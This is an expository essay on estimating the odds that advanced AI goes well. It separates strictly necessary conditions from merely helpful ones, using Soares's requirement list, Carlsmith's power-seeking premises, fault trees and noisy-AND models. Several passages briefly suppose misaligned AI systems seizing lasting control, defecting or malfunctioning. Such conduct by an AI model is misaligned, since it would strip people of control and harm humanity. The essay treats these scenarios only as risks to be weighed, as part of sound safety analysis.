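# Necessary and merely helpful conditions in lists of what must go right with advanced AI

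## What a requirement list claims, and two meanings of "must"

A requirement list sets out conditions that, according to its author, must all hold for advanced AI to turn out well. Writers who expect AI to end in disaster often use such a list to argue that, because each condition is doubtful, humanity is unlikely to meet them all. How far this conclusion follows depends on what "must" means for each item. It can mean that success is impossible without the item, or only that the item would help a good deal. Multiplying the items' probabilities makes sense if every item is indispensable, but it tends to underestimate the chance of success if some are merely helpful.

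"Advanced AI" here usually means artificial general intelligence (AGI). *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) defines AGI as a hypothetical system that equals or surpasses human performance on all or almost all cognitive tasks. In *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025) at Google DeepMind plan for a more specific level, a system that matches or exceeds the 99th percentile of skilled adults on a wide range of non-physical tasks.

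The glossary by Bengio and colleagues defines alignment as an AI system's propensity to use its capabilities in line with human intentions, values or norms, whether those of developers, users or society as a whole. Misalignment is a propensity to use them in ways that conflict with those intentions, values or norms. Shah and colleagues use "misalignment" more narrowly, for cases where the system knowingly causes harm against its developer's intent. A system that faithfully serves a developer with bad aims could therefore count as misaligned under the broad definition but not the narrow one, so "the first AGI must be aligned" is a different requirement under each.

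"Turn out well" needs the same care, because an estimator has to state exactly which outcome the list treats as success before estimating anything. One reasonable choice is "no extinction and no permanent loss of human control through AI". *AI Survival Stories*, by the philosophers Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne, instead counts extinction, near-extinction and the loss of people's ability to make meaningful choices as failures to survive. It does not count a world where AI systems hold political control but leave people a good deal of freedom in their personal lives. The item "humans keep political control over AI" is therefore required under the first definition, more or less by stipulation, but not under the second, though it may well help.

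### A list that makes failure the default

Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that works on AI risk, posted *AGI ruin scenarios are likely (and disjunctive)* under his forum name, So8res (2022). The post lists what must go right with advanced AI under three top-level headings. The overall state of the world has to allow someone to deploy AI to make things good. Researchers have to solve technical alignment well enough that good people could do so. The internal dynamics of the organizations involved have to lead them to deploy an AGI for that purpose. Soares wrote that "destroying the world is the default" and put the chance of ruin within our lifetimes above 90%.

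A list like this gives that impression because only one combination of outcomes meets every condition. Three conditions that can each hold or fail make eight combinations, and all three hold in only one of them. With ten conditions, it is one in 1,024. These combinations need not be equally likely, and if every condition is nearly certain, the one in which they all hold has most of the probability. But a reader who accepts that each condition is both required and doubtful has already accepted that success is a narrow target.

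### Fuel and a good map

Suppose a driver wants to reach a distant town by car before dark, and a friend says, "You must take enough fuel and you must take a good map." The two "musts" mean different things. The driver can't get there without enough fuel, but without a good map the driver may get lost, or may follow the road signs, ask at a petrol station and arrive a little later in the afternoon.

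Conditional probability makes the difference exact. Write S for success and C for some condition. P(S | C), read "the probability of S given C", is the probability of success in the cases where the condition holds:

P(S | C) = P(S and C) / P(C)

The fallback probability, P(S | not C), is the probability of success when the condition fails. Suppose drivers arrive on time on 90 out of 100 such trips with a good map, and on 60 out of 100 without one. Then P(S | C) is 0.9 and the fallback probability is 0.6. If the condition is having fuel, the fallback probability is zero.

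A strictly necessary condition is one without which success has probability zero:

P(S | not C) = 0

A probability-raising condition makes success more likely, though success can happen without it:

P(S | C) > P(S | not C) > 0

If the two conditional probabilities are equal, the condition is irrelevant to success, as the color of the car presumably is.

The comparison P(S | C) > P(S | not C) has a long history in the philosophy of causation. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Probabilistic Causation* (1997) gives the example of smoking, which raises the probability of lung cancer even though some smokers never develop it and some non-smokers do. The inequality can also hold when C doesn't cause S. In another example from the same entry, a falling barometer makes a storm more likely but doesn't cause it, since low air pressure causes both. An item on a requirement list can work like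 the barometer. Good internal discipline at an AI company might raise the probability of success partly because it is a sign of a competent world, in which other things go well too. Such a sign is as useful as a cause for estimating how likely success is, but much less useful for deciding what to fund.

### All of them, or any one of them

The probability that several conditions hold together is their joint probability, and the chain rule gives it. For three conditions A, B and C:

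P(A and B and C) = P(A) × P(B | A) × P(C | A and B)

Each factor after the first is conditional on everything before it. Suppose, with invented numbers for Soares's three headings, that the world's state has a 50% chance of being favorable. Suppose also that in a favorable world researchers have a 60% chance of solving alignment, and that if they do, the organizations have a 70% chance of acting well. The probability of all three is then 0.5 × 0.6 × 0.7 = 0.21. Multiplying this way gives the exact joint probability for any events, provided the conditional probabilities are correct.

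A common shortcut is to multiply the plain probabilities P(A), P(B) and P(C), ignoring the "given" parts. This works when the conditions are independent, meaning that learning whether some hold doesn't change the probability of the others. Two conditions at 50% each have a joint probability of 25% if they are independent, but 50% if they always hold or fail together. Soares grants that his items are correlated.

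In a requirement list, success depends on every condition holding. In other arguments, any one condition is enough. Cappelen and colleagues, for example, describe four layers of safety, any one of which would let humanity survive. Scientific barriers may stop AI from becoming extremely powerful, or humanity may ban the research. Failing that, powerful systems may have goals that keep them from destroying humanity, or people may reliably detect and disable the systems that would. Suppose, for illustration, that each layer has an independent 50% chance of working. Humanity then survives unless all four fail, so the chance of survival is 1 − 0.5⁴, or about 94%. If survival instead required all four to work, the chance would be 0.5⁴, or about 6%.

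Arguments for disaster can be conjunctive too. Joseph Carlsmith (2022), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, sets out six premises that must all be true for misaligned, power-seeking AI to cause an existential catastrophe by 2070. He puts the probability at about 5% in a condensed version with three premises. Using low-end and high-end estimates for the original six, he gets a range of about 1% to about 40%. Even if one of his premises is false, AI could still cause a catastrophe of a kind he leaves out, such as by empowering the wrong people.

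| Argument | What success takes | What disaster takes |
|---|---|---|
| Soares | every condition holds | any one condition fails |
| Cappelen and colleagues | any one of four layers works | all four layers fail |
| Carlsmith | any one of six premises is false (for this kind of catastrophe) | all six premises are true |

The Effective Altruism Forum's topic page *Conjunctive vs. disjunctive risk models* uses Carlsmith and Soares as its two examples and gives a probability bound for each type of model. If a disaster requires several conditions together, it can be no more likely than the least likely condition. If any one of several conditions would cause the disaster, it can be no less likely than the most likely condition. Similarly, if success strictly requires a condition that has a 10% chance of holding, the probability of success is at most 10%, however well everything else goes. A merely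 helpful condition sets no such limit. Both types of model are simplifications, as the topic page notes, because a real disaster might result from two conditions together or from a third alone.

### The same claim from two sides

Soares's title calls ruin "disjunctive", meaning that any of several things would bring it about, while his list is a conjunction of things that must go right. These descriptions are consistent. The philosopher Georg Henrik von Wright, whose definition appears in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Necessary and Sufficient Conditions*, took B to be a necessary condition of A when the absence of B is a sufficient condition of the absence of A. "Researchers must solve alignment if humanity is to survive" therefore makes the same claim as "failure to solve alignment is enough, by itself, for humanity not to survive". If every item on the list is necessary in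 this sense, "many things must go right" means the same as "many things can each cause ruin". For example, if three independent conditions each have an 80% chance of holding, all three hold with probability 0.512, and at least one fails with probability 0.488. If all three are necessary, the probability of ruin is at least 0.488.

Restating an item this way is useful because the second wording is often harder to accept. "The organizations that build AGI must have good internal dynamics" sounds like common sense. If "must" is strict, it means the same as "Bad internal dynamics are enough for ruin, even if the rest of the world is in good shape and the alignment problem is solved", which is a bold claim that needs its own argument. Someone who accepts the first sentence but not the second was probably reading "must" the way the driver's friend used it about the map.

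Writers who list ways to fail can confuse the two meanings of "must" just as easily. In *Disjunctive Scenarios of Catastrophic AI Risk*, Sotala describes many ways things could go wrong, including several routes by which an AI might become dangerously capable or gain autonomy, and observes that any one of them "could lead to disaster". But a route that could lead to disaster won't necessarily do so. If a route ends in catastrophe three times in ten, avoiding it is a probability-raising condition of success, not a necessary one. Writing that humanity *must* avoid it strengthens the claim without adding any evidence.

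The conjunctive or disjunctive form of an argument settles little by itself. The forum post *AI doom is not only disjunctive* points out that any event can be written as an arbitrary number of conjunctions or disjunctions. For example, "researchers solve alignment" can stay one condition or be split into ten. The post treats the risk from any particular AGI project as conjunctive and relatively unlikely, and the risk from all projects over time as disjunctive and more likely. Splitting an event into more steps should not change its probability, but people who do it often end up with an estimate that is too low, an error that the AI-risk writer Eliezer Yudkowsky named the multiple-stage fallacy.

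### Necessary is not sufficient

A condition is sufficient for success if it guarantees success. Necessary conditions need not be sufficient, even all together. In *The Concepts of Necessary Conditions and Sufficient Conditions*, Swartz (1997) uses air as an everyday example of a necessary condition, since humans cannot live without it. Yet a person with plenty of air can die of thirst. Similarly, a driver with a full tank and an excellent map can still fail to arrive because a bridge is closed.

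So a world could meet every requirement on a list and still come to grief. Soares leaves disasters from the misuse of AI out of his list, for instance, on the grounds that he would be fairly optimistic about them if everything on it had gone right. Fairly optimistic is short of certain. The full relation between a list and success has two parts:

P(S) = P(all hold) × P(S | all hold) + P(some fail) × P(S | some fail)

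The first part is the probability that the whole list is satisfied and success follows. If the list has a 20% chance of being satisfied, and success then follows 90% of the time, this part contributes 18%. The second part is the probability of succeeding with at least one item missing, which is zero if every item is strictly necessary. Reporting the product of the items' probabilities as the chance of success assumes that the list is sufficient and that every item is necessary. If the first assumption is false, it makes the estimate too high; if the second is false, it makes the estimate too low. The two errors can partly cancel, but not reliably.

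Anyone checking such an estimate should first write down what counts as success, because an item can be necessary for one outcome and only helpful for another. The next step is to ask whether success could happen without each item. If it could, the estimator works out how much the mistaken "must" has changed the estimate, first for that item alone and then allowing for links between items, since the failure of one condition can change the odds of the others. It is worth putting careful numbers on the conditions only after these steps. Routes to success that are missing from the list come last, because their contribution depends on how much probability the listed routes leave over.

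## Testing whether a condition is strictly necessary

An item isn't strictly necessary if success happens without it in even one possible future. Testing an item is therefore mostly a search for such a future, and it takes five steps. The first step determines which futures count, so the estimator has to do it before the others.

### Step 1: Fix the outcome, the horizon and the background

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a locked front door. Using the key is necessary for opening it without violence. If we drop the words "without violence", the key is no longer necessary, because a crowbar would also open the door.

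Whether a condition is necessary for advanced AI to go well depends on what counts as success. If success means a future in which most people live well, and AI does nearly all the work, the condition "ordinary people share in the wealth that AI produces" is hard to do without. If success means only that humanity avoids extinction, the condition isn't necessary, because humanity could survive for a thousand years with a few families owning everything and everyone else scraping by.

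Whether a condition is necessary can also depend on the time horizon. Richard Juggins's forum post *What Success Might Look Like* describes Alice, who runs a company whose AI is far more intelligent than any human. If Alice stopped making an effort, the AI systems would still run everything well for a long time. But if everyone in a position like hers stopped, human control would eventually fail. In that story, human diligence is therefore necessary for success that has to last indefinitely, but not for success over, say, the next twenty years.

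The philosopher J. L. Mackie called background assumptions the causal field. His *Causes and Conditions* (1965) points out that "What causes influenza?" is an incomplete question because it doesn't specify which people it is about. The virus is part of the answer for people in general, but not for a group who have all been exposed to it, because something present in every case can't explain why only some of them fell ill. The same feature can be a background assumption or a listed condition, but not both at once.

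Suppose an estimator assumes that someone builds AGI by 2040. A worldwide ban that prevents AGI until 2100 is then not a counterexample to the necessity of any item on the list, because the assumption excludes it. The result is then the probability of success *given* AGI by 2040, and the estimator has to label it that way. People often make the assumption when arguing that an item is necessary but forget it when they report the final number.

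### Step 2: Describe a world where the item fails and success still happens

A description of a world that avoids extinction without the listed condition has to respect the background assumptions and explain what happens instead, but it doesn't have to be likely. For example, a list might say that "the leading AI companies must cooperate on safety". In one possible world they never cooperate, but one company is so far ahead that it can go slowly without losing its lead, and it does. In another, they detest each other, but a regulator forces the same precautions on all of them. Either world shows that cooperation isn't strictly necessary for avoiding extinction.

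When the attempt fails, the reason shows what kind of necessity is involved. If the description contradicts itself, the condition is *logically necessary*. For example, nobody can remember an event that hasn't happened yet, because remembering, by definition, concerns the past. Likewise, "Humans don't lose control of AI forever" is logically necessary for success if the definition of success includes it.

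In other cases the description is consistent, but what it describes can't happen. This is *causal necessity*. For example, a story about people living without air contains no contradiction, but people need air to survive. Few items on AI lists are as well supported as that fact. Their causal necessity usually depends on an argument about what very capable systems would do, and an estimator who is 80% sure of that argument should be at most about 80% sure that the item is strictly necessary on that ground.

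Often, success without the condition is possible but far-fetched. Someone who crosses a desert without water might survive because of a freak rainstorm, but any sensible guide would still say that travelers must carry water. This is *practical necessity*, or "very likely needed". A practically necessary condition raises the probability of success, and its fallback probability (the chance of success without it) is low. An estimate should use that low probability rather than zero.

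### Step 3: Reword the item more weakly

Swartz discusses a textbook's list of conditions for hearing music from a Walkman, a portable cassette player. The list includes good batteries, but a Walkman can also run from a mains adapter, so good batteries aren't strictly necessary. The necessary condition is that "there is a proper power source".

The weaker condition needs its own probability, which is usually higher. If the batteries are good 70% of the time and some power source is available 95% of the time, 95% is the figure to multiply. An author can argue that the weaker condition is necessary and then estimate the probability of the stronger one, and this mistake can go unnoticed.

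Whether people must "solve the alignment problem" depends on what the phrase means. The forum post *What is it to solve the alignment problem* settles on a meaning between two extremes. On the minimal meaning, it would be enough to build an AGI that can perform one technologically demanding task with a less than 50% chance of killing everyone. The most demanding meaning would require people to be confident that their solutions hold for systems as intelligent as physics allows. It is easy to doubt that people will meet the demanding standard, but they could survive without meeting it, for instance by never building systems that powerful. Something closer to the minimal version is easier to defend as necessary, and also easier to achieve.

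An estimator can weaken any condition on a list until nobody could deny that it is necessary. "Somebody does something that turns out to be adequate" is certainly necessary, but it is useless because it is just another way of saying that things turn out well. The estimator should stop at the weakest version whose probability one could still estimate separately from the probability of success.

### Step 4: Look for substitutes

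A traveler who has to cross a river can use a bridge or a boat, so neither is necessary on its own, but having one or the other may be. Mackie notes that people naturally express this sort of necessity by saying that either of two things will do "but nothing else will". The claim that nothing else will do needs the most support. It is false here if the river freezes in winter, because the traveler could then walk across.

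Mackie's own subject was causes, and his best-known example is a house fire. Investigators conclude that a short-circuit caused it. They know that the short-circuit wasn't necessary for a fire, since an overturned oil stove could have started one. Nor was it sufficient, since nothing would have burned without flammable material nearby, or with a sprinkler in the right spot. But the short-circuit, the flammable material and the missing sprinkler were sufficient together, and without the short-circuit the other two would not have started a fire. Mackie called such a factor an INUS condition, an *insufficient* but *necessary* part of a condition that is itself *unnecessary* but *sufficient*. In symbols, with A for the short-circuit:

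fire if and only if (A and X) or Y

X stands for the other things that had to accompany the short-circuit, and Y for all the other ways a fire can start.

Some factors are part of every way an outcome can come about. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Regularity and Inferential Theories of Causation* (2021) lists oxygen both in the set of factors that includes the short-circuit and in another that includes an arsonist and petrol. No house burns without oxygen, so it is also necessary for the fire. Mackie's definition allows a factor to be both part of a set and necessary, and he gives the example of the yellow fever virus, which causes yellow fever and is necessary for it.

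To test whether an item on a requirement list is strictly necessary, the estimator writes out the routes to success and checks whether the item appears in all of them. For example, there might be only two routes. In one, companies build AGI, alignment methods work, and the companies apply them. In the other, governments ban AGI and can detect violations. The first route needs working alignment methods, but the second can succeed without them. Someone who has spent ten years on the first route will sincerely say that humanity must have working alignment methods, which is true of that route but not of success in general. Many false claims of strict necessity probably start this way. It is also far easier to learn that a factor matters than that nothing could replace it. As Mackie observes, people can know that a short-circuit caused a fire without being able to list the other ways it could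 have started.

Engineers approach the same question with fault trees. A fault tree starts from an unwanted result, the "top event", and works back through the component failures that could produce it. An OR gate means that any one of the failures below it is enough, and an AND gate means that all of them must occur. PTC's *Fussell-Vesely Importance* defines a cut set as a set of basic events whose occurrence causes the top event. A cut set is minimal if removing any of its events would leave a set that no longer causes the top event.

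Suppose a machine has two cooling pumps that share one power supply, and either pump can cool it alone. The machine overheats if the power fails or if both pumps fail, so the minimal cut sets are {power} and {pump 1, pump 2}. The power supply is a single point of failure because it forms a minimal cut set of size one. ReliaSoft's *Minimal Cut Sets* recommends using cut sets to find such points, and adds that the longer a cut set is, the less vulnerable the system is to that combination of events.

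In this example, "the power works" is strictly necessary for cooling, and so is "pump 1 or pump 2 works", but "pump 1 works" is not. A list of ten strictly necessary conditions therefore corresponds to a fault tree with ten single points of failure under one OR gate at the top.

Industries where failures are rare but disastrous have long used the method. According to NASA's *Fault Tree Handbook with Aerospace Applications* (2002), the nuclear industry took up probabilistic risk assessment after the Three Mile Island accident of 1979. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission wrote its own *Fault Tree Handbook* partly as the text for a course it had run since 1975. At NASA, an early calculation gave an unacceptably low probability of mission success, which discouraged the agency from using quantitative analysis until after it lost the space shuttle Challenger in 1986.

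### Step 5: Check for restatement and overlap

Some items pass every earlier step because they restate the definition of success. If success means that AI doesn't permanently take control from humans, then "no AI system seizes lasting control" is necessary by definition. Its probability already accounts for the chance that alignment fails, that regulators stop paying attention, or that anything else on the list goes wrong. Multiplying it by the probabilities of the other items counts those risks twice.

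An item can also follow from another item. Suppose a list includes both "researchers find a method that aligns AGI", with a probability of 0.6, and "developers align the first AGI by a method that researchers have found", with a probability of 0.5. The second can't hold without the first, so the probability that both hold is 0.5, but multiplying the two figures wrongly gives 0.3. Both items may be necessary, but the first adds no risk beyond the second, so the estimator should remove it.

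A list of necessary conditions can also include consequences of success by mistake. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy considers the sentence "If Audrey wins the race, we will celebrate". If the sentence is true and there is no celebration, Audrey didn't win. The celebration is therefore a necessary condition of her victory in the formal sense, although it comes afterwards and didn't help her win. "People in 2200 look back on the transition with relief" would be a consequence of this kind on a list about advanced AI.

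### Legg's three properties

DeepMind co-founder Shane Legg presented an unusually explicit list at an AI safety workshop. In *System Two Safety*, Legg (2023) defines a safe AGI as one at least as ethical and as aligned with human values as a competent, highly ethical person. He names three "necessary properties" of such a system. It needs a world model (an understanding of how the world works and what actions lead to) and robust reasoning, both at human level or better. Its builders must also give it a clear specification of the values and ethics it should follow. He says all AGI safety plans must solve these problems and that "You can't get around them."

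Legg defines success as a property of a machine, whereas most requirement lists are about what happens to humanity. If success means no extinction and no permanent loss of control, a lasting ban on AGI would achieve it without any of the three properties. An AGI with patchy reasoning might also achieve it if its operators checked every consequential action before it took effect. The three properties are at most necessary for building a safe AGI in Legg's sense, and a reader who copies them into a list about human survival is applying them to a different outcome.

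The first two properties hold up well as necessary conditions for the outcome Legg does define, partly because they restate it. He defines an AGI as an agent that can do at least the kinds of cognitive things people typically do, and it is hard to see how an agent could do those things if it understood the world much less well than people do. He adds reliability, arguing that a powerful agent with a flaky world model would make mistakes no competent person would make, and so isn't safe. The two properties also overlap, and Legg calls them very related, so multiplying separate probabilities for them would probably exaggerate the difficulty.

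It is more doubtful that an AGI's values must be specified. Legg defends this condition on the grounds that the alternative is an agent with unspecified values. But the highly ethical person he uses as a benchmark never received a clear specification. People learn their ethics from parents, friends, books and a good deal of trial and error, and an AI might conceivably acquire acceptable values in a similar way. The weaker condition, that the system must somehow end up with acceptable values, avoids this objection but comes close to repeating the definition of a safe AGI.

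A possible substitute for value alignment is an AGI that follows its users' instructions, which the forum post *Instruction-following AGI is easier and more likely than value aligned AGI* treats as a separate target. Juggins doubts that this avoids the problem, because a system that follows instructions perfectly has to do what people mean, not just what they say. That requires understanding their values and acting on them, so the system behaves as if it held those values itself. Juggins also suggests a continuum that starts with fairly naive instruction-following, which helpful chatbots already manage. Instruction-following looks like a real substitute at the naive end of the continuum, but much less so near the perfect end.

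The forum post *Shane Legg's necessary properties for every AGI safety plan* objects that his list of three properties ignores other people, who could use AGI systems to cause chaos. This objection is about whether the properties are sufficient, and it would stand even if all three were necessary. Legg says only that if all three are fully satisfied, developers could construct an agent that chooses the most ethical action at least as well as a competent human.

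### Brundage's scorecard

Miles Brundage published the scorecard *Scoring Humanity's Progress on AI Governance* (2023) while he worked at OpenAI. He sets a high bar for success, which includes building a much better and fairer world as well as avoiding catastrophe. He expects success to require "some or all" of the ingredients he lists, and maybe others. Yet each graded entry has a line headed "Why it's necessary", and the reasons given there vary a good deal in strength.

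| What has to happen | Grade | Brundage's reason, in brief | What the reason supports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared understanding of AI's benefits and dangers | B- | It makes cooperation more likely | A probability-raising condition |
| Technical tools for safety and policy | C- | Managing risks takes technical capacity as well as the will to do it | Necessity of some technical capacity, if AGI is built |
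| Regulation of high-stakes AI | C+ | Private incentives may conflict with the common good, and people may be unable to coordinate | A probability-raising condition |
| Public input and legitimate decisions | D+ | Without them, AI may concentrate power or be badly managed | Perhaps necessity for a fairer world, but not for survival |
| Societal resilience | F | Deception, civil war or stable totalitarianism could follow | A probability-raising condition |
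| Differential technological development (favoring protective uses of technology over harmful ones) | D+ | Without it, misaligned AGIs will eventually outmatch people, or people will misuse AGIs badly | Necessity, if the prediction is right |

Only the last reason predicts outright what will happen if the ingredient is missing. Most of the others use "may", "could" or "more likely", which suit a condition that raises the probability of success. It is also easy to find coherent counterexamples, though none would be comfortable to rely on. Governments might disagree completely about how dangerous AI is and still adopt strict rules, some from fear of catastrophe and some to protect jobs. Regulation might also stay weak while the few developers who can afford the largest models happen to be careful.

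The entries overlap too. AI literacy appears under both societal resilience and differential technological development, and the latter also covers investment in societal defenses generally. Brundage treats shared understanding as a leading indicator of the other categories, but says he mostly kept that out of their grades to keep them somewhat independent. That is sensible for a scorecard, which is meant to show each area separately, but anyone estimating a joint probability would have to account for the connection.

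If every "Why it's necessary" heading in Brundage's list is literally true, and his F means a 5% chance, then success is at most 5% likely. His grades aren't probabilities, and he doesn't multiply them, but he opens by calling success doable. The "some or all" in his introduction therefore reflects his view better than the repeated heading.

### One good future in detail

Juggins's post is even easier to misread, because it describes a single successful world at length. In that world, superintelligent AI is everywhere, a global institution manages the risks, and nobody is planning a war. AI systems seek constant feedback from people and from one another. Juggins calls the scenario a realistic target, not a prediction, and introduces the features of its control system as things that "may need to be true".

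A careless reader could turn these features into twenty requirements, give each a generous 80%, multiply them as if they were independent, and get about 1%. That is at best the chance of this particular future. The same future includes a large part of the population that is deeply unhappy about AI and wishes none of it had happened. Nobody would list that unhappiness as a requirement, though it is as much a part of the description as the global institution.

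Juggins marks some features of the scenario as optional. The scenario has several competing kinds of superintelligent AI, but this isn't "load-bearing", and readers may imagine a single kind instead. The date when robots reach roughly human ability isn't load-bearing either. Juggins writes about the daily details of how people and AI work together: "I'm not saying it has to happen like this."

Other features are harder to classify. Juggins wants people to always be able to revise AI's goals, as opposed to a static target, where developers specify a set of values once and AI follows it permanently. Juggins thinks a static target is a bad bet, but allows that people could adopt one later if they found an excellent solution. Whether that future counts as success depends on how success is defined, as it did for "humans keep political control over AI". If success excludes permanent loss of human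 control, an AI that nobody can ever redirect seems to count as a failure, even if it treats people well.

A better candidate for strict necessity is the post's condition that a small number of malfunctioning or defecting AI systems must not be strong enough to bring down the whole system. It is hard to describe a lasting success without this condition, because some AI systems will eventually malfunction or defect and the collapse would be irreversible. In fault-tree terms, no small group of AI systems may be a cut set. The condition also leaves open how people would achieve it, which is typical of conditions that pass all five steps.

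### What a failed search proves

Failing to find a counterexample doesn't prove that none exists. The textbook author who listed five conditions for hearing a Walkman overlooked the mains adapter, even though anyone could pick up the device and examine it. He also thought his list was sufficient, but Swartz's students quickly found more conditions, including that the listener must not be deaf. Lists about advanced AI concern technology that doesn't exist yet and institutions that may have changed considerably by the time it does. It helps to have people who disagree with a list look for counterexamples, since its author has usually spent years thinking about one route.

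Only an argument from the definition of success, or from a well-supported claim about how the world works, can establish strict necessity. If the search fails and no such argument is available, it is more honest to assign a small fallback probability, perhaps 1% or 2%, than zero.

A counterexample may be extremely unlikely and still show that a condition isn't strictly necessary. For example, friendly aliens could arrive before a catastrophe and repair every misaligned system on Earth. This story is coherent, so human alignment research isn't strictly necessary for survival, but the story should have a negligible effect on anyone's estimate. It shows only that the probability of success without the condition isn't zero. Estimating that probability requires considering all the ways success could happen without the condition, not just the one in the counterexample.

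## How much the estimate changes when a helpful condition is treated as required

Raising the assumed chance of success without a condition from zero to 2% makes no practical difference to the estimate for some conditions but changes it greatly for others. The size of the change depends on how likely the condition is to hold, and on how the chance of success without it compares with the chance with it.

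### One condition

Write p for the probability that the condition holds, a for P(S | C), and b for the fallback probability, P(S | not C). Success can happen in futures where the condition holds and in futures where it fails, so

P(S) = pa + (1 − p)b

Someone who treats the condition as required sets b to zero and keeps only pa.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that there is a 30% chance the leading AI companies share their safety research, and that success is 60% likely if they do and 20% likely if they don't. Out of 1,000 possible futures, the companies share their research in 300, and 180 of those turn out well. They don't share it in the other 700, and 140 of those turn out well anyway. The correct estimate of success is 320 in 1,000, or 32%. An estimator who thinks sharing is required counts only the 180 and reports 18%. Correcting the mistake lowers the estimated probability of failure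 from 82% to 68%.

The fallback ratio, r, is b divided by a. It is zero for a strictly necessary condition and one for an irrelevant one. Here it is 0.2/0.6, so success is a third as likely without the condition as with it. Dividing the correct estimate by the mistaken one gives a correction factor:

(pa + (1 − p)b) / pa = 1 + r(1 − p)/p

With p = 0.3 and r = 1/3, the factor is 1.78, which raises the estimate from 18% to 32%. The factor depends only on p and r, which is convenient because people often have a rough idea of how much a failed condition would hurt the chance of success long before they can say how likely success is overall.

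The term (1 − p)/p is the odds against the condition. For a condition with a 90% chance of holding, it is one ninth, but for a condition with a 10% chance it is nine. The same fallback ratio therefore matters far more for an unlikely condition:

| Probability that the condition holds | Factor if r = 0.05 | Factor if r = 0.2 | Factor if r = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 1.01 | 1.02 | 1.06 |
| 0.5 | 1.05 | 1.20 | 1.50 |
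| 0.3 | 1.12 | 1.47 | 2.17 |
| 0.1 | 1.45 | 2.80 | 5.50 |

In a pessimistic argument, the least likely items lower the product of the probabilities the most. Someone with limited time to check a list should start with them, because wrongly treating a 90% item as required changes the estimate little.

The estimate can rise by a large factor without overturning the conclusion. If p = 0.1, a = 0.6 and r = 0.2, it rises from 6% to about 17%, and failure is still 83% likely. On these numbers, a writer would be right to conclude that things will probably end badly, but probably wrong to conclude that there is almost no chance of success and so it hardly matters what anyone does.

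### Several conditions

People who build Bayesian networks face the same problem. A Bayesian network models events as points in a diagram, with arrows from each event to those whose probability it directly affects. If an outcome depends on several conditions, the simplest model is an AND gate, which produces the outcome only when every condition holds. A *noisy-AND* gate sometimes produces the outcome even when a condition is missing.

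Maaskant and Druzdzel, in *An Independence of Causal Interactions Model for Opposing Influences*, separate perfect requirements from requirements that are "not absolutely necessary". In their pregnancy example, being female is a perfect requirement, and sexual intercourse is an imperfect one because artificial insemination can replace it. In their model, each failed requirement blocks the outcome with some probability d. The chance that none of the failed requirements blocks the outcome is the product of their 1 − d terms, so 1 − d corresponds to the fallback ratio r.

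Write s for the probability of success if every condition holds. If the conditions are independent and each failure multiplies the chance of success by its own r, then

P(S) = s × (p₁ + r₁(1 − p₁)) × (p₂ + r₂(1 − p₂)) × ...

with one bracket for each condition. A bracket is an average over two cases. With probability p the condition holds and the chance of success is unaffected, and with probability 1 − p it fails and the chance shrinks by a factor of r. Setting every r to zero leaves the familiar product of the p's.

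Suppose five conditions each have a 50% chance of holding, and success is certain if they all hold. If all five are necessary, the chance of success is 0.5⁵, or 3.1%. If each has a fallback ratio of 0.2, the chance is 0.6⁵, or 7.8%. With a ratio of 0.5, it is 0.75⁵, or 23.7%. The extra probability comes from futures in which at least one condition fails and success still occurs.

| Conditions that fail | Share of futures | Adds to P(S) if r = 0.2 | Adds to P(S) if r = 0.5 |
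|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.1% | 3.1 points | 3.1 points |
| One | 15.6% | 3.1 points | 7.8 points |
| Two | 31.3% | 1.3 points | 7.8 points |
| Three | 31.3% | 0.3 points | 3.9 points |
| Four or five | 18.8% | 0.0 points | 1.1 points |

When r is 0.5, about two thirds of the chance of success comes from futures where one or two conditions fail and people succeed anyway. An estimator who treats all five conditions as required gives those futures no chance of success.

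The error also compounds as the list gets longer. With ten such conditions, the strict product is about 0.1%. It becomes 0.6% if every r is 0.2, and 5.6% if every r is 0.5, which is 58 times the strict figure. Real lists usually mix the two kinds of condition, which the formula allows because each condition has its own r. If three of the five are strictly necessary and the other two have a ratio of 0.5, the result is 0.5³ × 0.75², or 7.0%.

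For the same reason, a plan with fewer conditions isn't always more likely to work. The forum post *We Need Breadth-First AI Safety Plans* recommends surveying many plans at once, partly to find the paths to success that depend on the fewest conditions. That is a sensible first filter, but a plan with three strictly necessary conditions at 50% each has at most a 12.5% chance of working, while the plan above with five conditions and a ratio of 0.5 reaches 23.7%. An estimator comparing plans needs to know how much each failure would lower the chance of success, as well as how many conditions there are.

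### Getting the ratios, and when they don't multiply

With ten conditions, it is impractical to estimate the chance of success separately for all 1,024 combinations. The noisy-AND needs only s and ten fallback ratios, one for each condition. To get each ratio, the estimator supposes that only that condition fails, estimates the chance of success, and divides it by s.

Maaskant and Druzdzel ask such a question about a burning building, where one requirement for casualties is that people are still inside. They ask how likely casualties are if the building is empty, the fire spreads slowly, the fire escapes are inaccessible and nobody controls the fire quickly. The answer isn't quite zero, because the report that the building is empty may be wrong, or firefighters may die. A question about AI can take the same form: "If the companies share nothing, but alignment methods work and governments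 behave sensibly, how likely is a good outcome?"

Maaskant and Druzdzel also tested whether people can estimate numbers of this kind. They had 24 students play a game with four inputs and one output for 160 rounds. The students then estimated the probability of success for all 16 combinations of inputs, as well as the separate strength of each input. The separate strengths reproduced what the students had seen slightly better, but the difference wasn't statistically significant. This only mildly supports using the noisy-AND on a requirement list. The game's inputs were causes and barriers rather than requirements, and the game followed the multiplying rule, so the students never saw a case in which the rule was false.

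The rule is false when failures interact. Maaskant and Druzdzel require that each factor act through a separate mechanism, with no significant interaction between the mechanisms. *Generating Conditional Probabilities for Bayesian Networks* describes the same restriction on the noisy-OR, the counterpart model in which any one of several causes can produce the effect, and on its generalizations. In these models, the causes must act "without synergy". Items on AI lists often break this restriction, and two failures together can do more or less harm than the rule implies.

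Multiplying gives too high an estimate when two conditions can substitute for each other. Suppose either government inspectors or the companies' own safety teams can catch a dangerous system. If one fails, the other usually catches it, so each condition has a fallback ratio of 0.9. If both fail, the chance of success drops to perhaps 10% of what it was, but multiplying the two ratios gives 81%. If each condition has a 50% chance of holding and s = 1, multiplying gives an overall estimate of 90%, whereas the correct figure is 72.5%. The simplest repair is to merge the two into one condition, "somebody competent inspects dangerous systems", and estimate its probability and ratio directly.

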